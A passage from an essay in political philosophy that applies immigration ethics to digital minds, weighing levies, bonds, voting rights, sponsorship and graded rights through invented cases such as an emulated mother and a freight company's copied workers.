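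To estimate demand for digital minds, Shiller goes through possible uses, such as virtual friends, therapists and office workers, and estimates how many people would adopt each one. For supply, he projects the total capacity of AI chips and calculates how many digital minds a small share of it could run. That share is 0.01 percent in his moderate scenario and 0.1 percent in his optimistic one. He concludes that computing power is unlikely to be the main constraint, and that a good deal depends on how comfortable people feel with machines that resemble persons.

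His definition of a digital mind is broader than the one relevant here. He counts systems that show several observable traits, including consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. He also counts each role separately, so one model on one cluster of chips that serves as a friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred digital minds. If none of those friends has any experiences, the public owes them nothing. A government therefore can't use his figures to work out how many minds it would have to protect.

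In Shiller's median projection, most digital minds are products for consumers, such as virtual friends, secretaries and characters in computer games. A few scenarios with enormous numbers pull up the average across all his scenarios, and in those few, most of the minds instead replace office workers or take part in simulations. He explains that the number of virtual friends probably depends on how many humans want one, but the number of workers need not. A limit on numbers would therefore matter much more for requests like the freight company's than for requests like Ruth's.

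*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that one would exist by 2030 and 65 percent by 2100. Many expected that within a decade of the first one, digital minds together might have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans. That total could come from a few minds with very rich experiences or from a great many simpler ones. The survey probably underrepresents people who think digital minds are impossible, since its respondents included researchers who specialise in them.

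Neither source estimates what it would cost to protect a digital mind, and nobody has had to do it yet.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 100,000 residents run small businesses and each creates one digital worker. Protecting each worker costs the public $500 a year, mostly for inspectors and courts, and the other 9.9 million residents split the cost equally. These numbers are invented. The total is $50 million, so each of the others pays about $5 a year.

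A cost of $5 a year would be a weak justification for a ban. A human child costs the public far more than $500 a year once she starts school, and her parents' neighbours have to pay whether or not they like children.

Now suppose that each host runs 100 copies. There are then 10 million digital minds, one for every human, and protecting them costs $5 billion. Each of the other residents pays about $505 a year, and a family of four pays about $2,020. The cost per mind and the number of hosts have not changed, but the hosts, who are one percent of the population, have multiplied everyone else's bill by a hundred and could do so again next year.

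The calculation assumes that the hundredth copy costs as much to protect as the first. It might cost less if one inspector could check a whole server at once, or more if companies with many copies treated each one worse. The calculation also leaves out anything the workers contribute.

A government has to judge the freight company's request by the rule that would apply to every company making the same request. In this country, the company's four thousand copies would cost $2 million, or about 20 cents for each of the 9.9 million others, and the company can fairly say that nobody would notice. If a thousand companies made the same request, the cost would be about $202 each, but every company could still make that argument. For the same reason, a government can't evaluate digital minds by comparing one of them with one birth when hosts are free to make as many copies as they like.

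Opponents of digital minds can make a different mistake by counting every dislike as a cost. Suppose a survey finds that the average resident would pay $20 a year to live in a country without digital minds. Across 9.9 million people, that comes to $198 million a year, nearly four times the cost of protecting the first 100,000. If that counts as a cost of the association, the majority hardly needs any other argument. But the conservatives in Hidalgo's ChangeLand could also put a price on their dislike of Buddhism, and a liberal state wouldn't count that as a cost.

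A resident who pays for an inspector loses money whatever she thinks of digital minds. If she is upset only because she knows that a company somewhere employs one, she has lost only the chance to live in a country arranged the way she prefers. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a resident who fears that the minds will become dangerous. Her fear is also a feeling, but if the evidence supports it, the risk counts as a loss to her.

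### What a levy or a bond would remove

The simplest remedy for the $5 is to charge the host. If hosts paid a levy of $500 a year for each digital mind, the other residents would pay nothing towards protecting those minds. In the invented country, Owen would pay a little under $10 a week to have his mother in the study. The freight company would pay $2 million a year for four thousand workers, and would presumably stop making copies once the value of another copy, minus its running costs, fell below $500 a year.

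A levy stops if the host goes bankrupt or dies, but the mind still needs protection. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who could reproduce very quickly might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. They also mention permits, which a state could allocate by quota. If a fund earned 2 percent a year after inflation, a bond of $25,000 would pay $500 a year indefinitely. The freight company would need $100 million to post bonds for its four thousand workers. Running costs would be extra, and they might be much larger for a mind that could outlive its host.

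A bond is safer for the mind and for the public, but it would be harder on Owen, who can probably find $10 a week more easily than $25,000. A government could let private hosts pay the bond in instalments or insure against their own death. It has less reason to offer these terms to companies, because a company could then create many workers, take the profits and leave the public to look after them when it closed.

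The economists Guerreiro and Rebelo give some indirect support to charging for newcomers. They model the immigration policy that is best for natives in a country with a redistributive welfare system. If the government can tax immigrants and natives differently, free immigration is best. If it has to treat them alike, the best policy is to ban low-skill immigration and let high-skill workers in freely. The model counts only the welfare of natives and doesn't cover minds that can copy themselves, but it suggests that a government that can't charge separately for newcomers has more reason to keep some of them out. Hosts who want to avoid a ban therefore have a reason to accept a levy.

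Blake would not accept payment as an answer, since a burglar who leaves $500 on the kitchen table has still broken in. If Hidalgo is right that the mere existence of a new duty wrongs nobody, a levy removes most of the complaint, but not all of it, because some duties are hard to pay somebody else to perform. Suppose a flood threatens a data centre and a passing technician is the only person who can move the minds inside to safety. If she can do it easily, she ought to, just as she ought to pull a child out of a pond. The company's levy can compensate her afterwards, but it can't transfer her duty to someone else during the flood. This would hardly ever happen to anyone if there were only one mind in the country, but it could happen quite often if there were ten million.

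The company might offer to have its workers waive their claims to rescue. Lamey raises a similar possibility against Blake, in which an immigrant from a country that protects her rights signs a waiver releasing her new neighbours from every obligation to her. If unwanted obligations were the whole problem, Blake would have no reason left to exclude her. Lamey adds that there are good reasons not to offer such waivers. With digital minds, another reason is that a developer could create a worker that was happy to sign anything.

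A levy that covers the cost of protection does almost nothing for the dispatcher. It makes her digital rival $500 a year more expensive, but to save her job it would have to make the rival about as expensive as she is. A levy that high would work as a tariff rather than a payment for protection, and it would need its own justification. The government could spend the money on retraining or income support for people like her, but it would have to explain why companies that replaced their dispatchers with unconscious software paid nothing.

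Charging only for minds also gives companies a reason to avoid making them, or to hide that they have. Avoiding them may be welcome, since an unconscious planner can't suffer or demand wages. Hiding them would be dangerous, and Shiller already expects that some companies may make AI systems seem less human-like so that customers accept them more easily. If the tax depended on what a system said about itself, a company could save $500 a year on each worker by training it to deny having experiences, and the most vulnerable minds might go without the protection the tax is meant to fund.

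A levy also cannot compensate for political influence. Even without votes, ten million digital workers could write to legislators, post comments and argue with their human colleagues. Shiller points out that people's beliefs depend heavily on discussions with their peers, so digital minds in everyday life could give their makers considerable control over opinion. A rich company might gladly pay the levy for that control. Its payment would not remove the danger that Joshi saw for liberal institutions, and a cap on copies would reduce that danger more than a higher levy would.

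The freight company can therefore make a reasonable case for its first few workers if it pays for their protection and posts a bond for their upkeep. The $5 would disappear, and a ban would do little for the dispatcher as long as unconscious software could replace her anyway. The company's case for several thousand copies is much weaker, because a rule that let every company have as many would expose everyone else to burdens that money doesn't fully cover. Owen's request involves one mind. Under a levy, it would place almost no burden on his neighbours except a small share in the duty to rescue his mother, which most of them had while she was alive.

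## Allowing the association without political membership

A levy can pay for an inspector to check on Owen's mother, but it doesn't determine whether she can vote. If Owen's neighbours mainly object to sharing control of the country with digital minds, they could allow what he does in his study but deny such minds the vote. Ruth can live with her companion even if he can't vote, and the freight company would probably prefer workers who can't. This limit would be much narrower than a ban on creation, but it might require the country to keep people permanently under laws they have no say in.

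### Entry, settlement and citizenship

In *Freedom of Association Is Not the Answer*, Sarah Fine separates three powers that a state may claim over foreigners: to keep them from entering its territory, from settling there, and from becoming citizens. A state can use one without the others. Tourists enter without settling, and some people live abroad for decades on a residence permit without becoming citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts people as immigrants only if they move intending to stay indefinitely, which typically leaves out tourists, business travellers and foreign students.

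Wellman counts compatriots who never meet as associates because they govern the country together, so his argument directly supports only the power to decide who becomes a citizen. A Frenchwoman on a week's holiday in Ohio takes no part in governing the United States. Fine points out that citizens would need a right to control the territory, as well as a right to choose members, to stop her from settling there.

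Wellman can answer that a legitimate state does have authority over its territory. Laegaard replies that freedom of association belongs to the people, because only people can associate with one another, whereas territorial authority belongs to the state, because only the state can make and enforce law in a territory. He compares the state to a university whose students are free to form clubs. The university itself doesn't have that freedom, because it can't join a club. We might add that a club's right to choose its members doesn't let it decide who enters the campus.

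The people of a democracy can tell their state how to use its authority, but they still need a reason to use it to keep someone out. Their freedom to choose fellow citizens gives them one only if letting a person in leads to making him a citizen. Wellman therefore accepts private invitations for limited visits. Owen adds nobody to the electorate by having a foreign friend to stay for a month.

### Why residence leads to citizenship

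Wellman rejects any lesser grade of citizenship, so on his view the majority could not extend this allowance to let guests stay permanently without a vote. Michael Walzer gave the classic argument against such a status in *Spheres of Justice*, which discusses the guest workers of West Germany and similar countries in the early 1970s. They came on contracts with a particular employer and had to leave if they lost the job. Many lived in barracks, and none could vote.

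The guest workers had come willingly and could go home, but Walzer thought that agreeing once could justify an employment contract but not political power, because a government keeps changing the rules for the people it governs. He compared them to the metics of ancient Athens, resident foreigners who worked in the city and had to help defend it but had no political rights. He called both arrangements tyranny. In his view, a democracy that wants new workers must be prepared to make them citizens or get the work done without them.

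One might find this paternalistic, since a Turkish builder could reasonably prefer a German wage without a vote to no German wage at all. Wellman (2011), in *Guest Workers*, answers that nobody had to choose between the wage and the vote, because Germany could have hired the Turkish workers and given political rights to those who stayed long enough. Dissent's *Equal Rights for Foreign Resident Workers?* reports Carens's argument that long residence creates a claim to citizenship, but allows that unequal rights may be acceptable in the short term.

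If Wellman and Walzer are right, the majority's freedom to choose its fellow citizens gives it a reason to control settlement but not short visits. Sager, in *Political rights, republican freedom, and temporary workers*, would extend political rights even to temporary residents, because he thinks anyone who lives under a power they cannot check is unfree. His argument is more plausible for a worker on a three-year contract than for a tourist, but it makes visits harder to distinguish from stays.

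### Pevnick's separation of the two

Ryan Pevnick disputes that residence and membership have to go together. According to Mendoza (2015), in *Latino/a Immigration*, he reached this view by examining the argument that immigration undermines the trust a welfare state depends on, because citizens won't pay for programmes that also serve foreigners. Pevnick doubts this because he thinks trust depends more on how the institutions work than on whom they serve. But even if the argument succeeded, he says, it would justify only limits on claims to membership. A taxpayer who doesn't want to fund a newcomer's pension has a reason to deny her the pension, but not to stop her from renting a flat.

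Mendoza finds this persuasive but notes that it won't convince people who think citizenship requires a shared culture, since they deny that a country can separate residence from membership. Pevnick's theory, developed in *Justice in Immigration* (2008), also fits poorly with a permanent separation. If citizens own their institutions because they built and maintained them, a resident who has worked and paid tax for twenty years seems to have earned a share too.

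Hidalgo's *An Argument for Guest Worker Programs* defends residence without a vote more fully. His guest workers would have civil liberties such as free speech and a fair trial, along with emergency health care and police protection. They would not have welfare benefits, a public pension, access to every job, a vote or a right to stay indefinitely. In reply to Walzer, he points out that liberal states already admit tourists and foreign students on restricted terms, and that clear contracts let workers plan for their return. Most of Germany's guest workers did go home. Singapore and Hong Kong have run large temporary programmes for decades, though Hidalgo admits it is hardly a coincidence that neither is fully democratic.

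Hidalgo concedes that his case is inconclusive in some respects, and it covers only guest workers who later leave. His main reason for accepting their lower status is that they gain a great deal by coming. He cites an estimate that low-skilled Mexican migrants raise their wages by over 400 percent when they move to the United States. That reason doesn't apply to new digital minds, because they don't exist before they are created, so creating them as subordinates doesn't rescue them from poverty or anything else.

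### Existence, continued operation and a vote

For a digital mind made inside the country, creation corresponds to entry, continued operation to settlement, and political membership to citizenship. Ruth needs her companion to exist and keep running, and Owen needs the same for his mother. The freight company needs its workers to run for as long as it has routes to plan. None of them needs these minds to have a vote. If we could separate the three stages, the majority's freedom to choose its political associates would give it no reason to ban creation.

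But the argument against second-class residents is stronger for digital minds than it was for guest workers. The Turkish builder chose to come and was a citizen of Turkey. Walzer thought that even if the first metics had accepted their terms, their acceptance could not justify the status of their children, who had agreed to nothing. A digital mind made in Ohio is in the same position as those children, except that it doesn't inherit citizenship anywhere else. If it has the same moral standing as a human and is going to stay, creating it without any prospect of a vote wrongs it. And if the country must offer it a vote, the majority has a stake in whether it is created.

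Not every digital mind would be a person in this sense. A dog matters for its own sake, but hardly anyone thinks we wrong dogs by denying them the vote. A route planner that could suffer but couldn't understand an election would need protection from cruelty, but not a vote. Owen's mother, however, would presumably still have views about the governor, so this reason for withholding a vote wouldn't apply to her.

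Having a stake in someone's creation also doesn't entitle people to veto it. A child born in Ohio can vote at eighteen even if the neighbours disapprove of her parents. Digital minds differ in how many voters one person could create. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that if each running copy had one vote, most political power would go to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. In the invented country where each host ran a hundred workers, the ten million copies would outnumber the human voters, and the hosts, who are one percent of the population, could have chosen the copies' opinions.

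All the copies of one mind could share a single vote. This would be fair enough on the morning after the copying, when they would presumably agree about everything. After ten years of different jobs and friends, it would be like giving one vote to four thousand sisters. A better rule would cap the number of copies and let every adult resident vote, so that no existing mind had a lower status. (If Owen's emulation is his mother, the electorate only gets back a voter it lost when she died, unless his sister decides to run a copy as well.)

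The majority also can't refuse Owen's mother a vote merely because it dislikes the idea, and then use the rule against second-class residents to say that she mustn't exist because she would have no vote. Wellman's answer about the Germans applies here, since the oppression isn't necessary if the majority could end it by granting political rights. To rely on the rule, the majority needs an independent reason why granting those rights would be dangerous or unfair. It has such a reason for ten million copies, but it is hard to think of one for her.

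### A visit with nowhere to return to

Time limits are a less straightforward way to avoid these problems with digital workers than with human ones. The Turkish builder could take a train home when his permit expired. If Ohio allowed a company to create a digital worker on a two-year permit, the worker would have no home to return to, so somebody would have to delete it, suspend it or find it another machine.

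Deletion is the worst of these, though it is unclear exactly how it compares with a human death. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what counts as death for a being that can branch into several copies or be restored from a backup with its memories intact. Restoring a backup can limit the loss to a day or so, but a permit that ends in deletion allows no restoration. For a person, such a permit is very like a death sentence with the date set before birth.

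A suspended mind could at least be restarted. If a state suspended Ruth's husband for ten years and then restarted him, he might feel that no time had passed, but Ruth would be ten years older, and some of their friends might have died. If nobody committed to restarting him, his suspension would be hard to distinguish from deletion except by the cost of storage. Few human visitors would accept a visa that put them into an indefinite coma on its last day.

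Walzer's discussion of asylum suggests that the state would instead have to make the mind's temporary permit permanent if no other host would run it. He thought that a country may not expel refugees who have reached it and have no other safe place to live, at least while their numbers are small. A digital mind that no other host will run is in the same position from its first day. To set a time limit it could enforce, the state would have to require a guaranteed place elsewhere before anyone created the mind.

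Limited visits do make sense for minds that already live somewhere else. A companion whose usual server is in Canada could run in Ruth's house for the summer and return in September with his memories of the visit, and Wellman's allowance would cover him much as it covers a human guest. The freight company could hire foreign digital workers for the Christmas rush. But Ruth might not consider repeated summer visits a marriage, and neither arrangement helps Owen, whose mother has no server abroad.

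The usual ways of getting visitors to leave could be dangerous for digital minds. Hidalgo mentions proposals to hold back part of a guest worker's pay until he returns home, or to fine firms whose workers overstay. If Ohio fined the freight company for every digital worker still running after its contract ended, the cheapest way to comply would be to delete the workers before then. So the company should have to show that another host is running each worker.

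### Rights without a vote

If digital minds are going to stay, a state could give them economic rights and protection from harm but no vote. Companies already have a roughly similar status. They can own property, sign contracts and go to court, but they can't vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse list possible rights for digital people, including the rights to earn wages, own property, make contracts, sue humans who injure them, be protected from torture and be turned off if they choose.

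Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, examines a similar scheme, which he calls patchy rights, for AI systems that might or might not deserve the same consideration as humans. They would have full rights in some areas and none in others. He thinks a state would be more justified in denying them voting and reproduction than speech, travel or protection against robbery, assault and murder. Property is harder to settle because a person without any depends on other people's goodwill, and that dependence can easily become slavery, while unlimited property could give digital minds enormous power. Schwitzgebel suggests capping income and wealth at a generous middle-class level. Officials could also pause or modify a digital mind in more circumstances than they could restrain a human adult, provided they followed a formal process.

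This arrangement preserves Ruth's relationship almost completely. Her companion could live with her, earn a salary and leave her if he wanted to. Owen could have his mother in the study, and she could own her savings up to the ceiling, but she could no longer vote, as she had all her adult life. The freight company could keep its workers if it paid them and let them resign. The rule on reproduction would prevent the workers from copying themselves, but the rule would be pointless if the company could still copy them. The developers could build their settlement, but its digital residents would have no say in the laws of the country around it.

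A digital mind with patchy rights might live fairly well from day to day, but other people would decide when officials could pause it. The comparison with companies hides this problem, because a company can do without a vote only since its owners and employees can vote. Ruth's husband would have at most Ruth to vote on his behalf. Schwitzgebel himself says that if such systems deserve full equality, patchy rights leave them second-class citizens in an oppressive system. The arrangement is much easier to defend as a temporary stage. Walzer allowed a democracy to make newcomers wait for citizenship and meet conditions, as long as it didn't exclude them permanently.

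### Rights by degree

Schwitzgebel also considers giving all uncertain cases a lower level of protection. If the rules were modeled on those for animals, people could not torment a digital mind for fun and would need a good reason to delete one, but human convenience might well be reason enough. This would suit the freight company, which could use its workers and delete them after completing some paperwork. Ruth and Owen could keep their guests at home, but Owen's mother would have the same legal standing as a pet.

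A more elaborate version makes a system's rights proportional to the probability assigned to its being a person. Schwitzgebel imagines a system called Billy with a 15 percent chance of being a person. Billy might get a vote worth 15 percent of a human's and pay 85 percent tax on his income. In an emergency, a rescuer might save seven Billies rather than one human, but choose the human if there were only six Billies. Someone who assaulted Billy might face 15 percent of the usual penalty.

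Penalties of this kind can fail. If a swindler takes $1,000 from Billy and has to pay back only 15 percent of it, he keeps $850 and can do it again. Weighting votes also does little to stop copying. The freight company's four thousand workers would together have the influence of six hundred votes. To get the influence of four thousand, the company would need about 27,000 copies, but the weighting wouldn't prevent it from making them.

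How well the insiders do under this scheme depends on the number officials assign. An emulation of a human brain might get a higher number than a program designed to plan routes, so Owen's mother might be better off than the company's workers. Ruth could live with her husband, but the state would leave him only 15 percent of his salary. Whatever the number, the scheme would treat each particular mind wrongly, because Billy deserves a whole vote if he is a person and none if he isn't. We can reasonably let probabilities guide how much we risk for his sake, but it doesn't seem possible to give a person 15 percent of political equality.

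### A human sponsor

A state could instead allow a digital mind to live in the country if a named human took responsibility for it. The sponsor would keep it running, post any bond and answer officials' questions about how it was doing. Ruth and Owen are natural sponsors, since each wants to look after one particular mind. The developers could each sponsor a neighbour. If every human could sponsor only one or two minds, the freight company would have to find several thousand volunteers among its employees and customers.

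Sponsorship limits the number of digital minds without requiring officials to measure anyone's probability of being a person, and it doesn't interfere with most relationships. The danger is that it makes the mind dependent on one human. Walzer's guest workers had to leave the country if they lost their jobs, which gave their employers great power over them. A digital husband who would stop running if his wife withdrew her sponsorship is even worse off, and his staying with her would be weak evidence that he wants to. Ruth's claim depends on his being willing, so she also has a reason to want him to be free to leave.

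The mind therefore needs a right to change sponsors without the old sponsor's permission, and a public body has to take over when the mind can't find a new one. With those safeguards, sponsorship begins to resemble the guardianship of a child, which leaves room for affection and ends when the child grows up. Sponsorship would have to end for digital persons too, because a sponsor can't consent to laws on someone's behalf for fifty years, even if he can pay her bills for that long.

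The developers may prefer another arrangement, which Schwitzgebel mentions but defers discussing. People could create such minds only in separate societies, where the minds would be free and equal to the humans who volunteered to join. The settlement's digital residents could elect its council and serve on it. But if the surrounding state still controlled the electricity supply and decided when to pause a mind, these residents would be subject to a government they had no part in choosing. Full equality might require the settlement to become almost independent, and a majority that worried about digital voters might worry more about a neighboring digital country.

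For Ruth and Owen, a workable compromise would combine a sponsor the mind can replace, economic and protective rights from the start, and a date after which it can apply for political membership. The country would then gain two voters, one of whom was previously a voter there. The freight company can't make the same offer, because if its four thousand workers are persons, the country must eventually let them vote or keep them as a subordinate class. To avoid both outcomes, the company should plan its routes with software that isn't a person.
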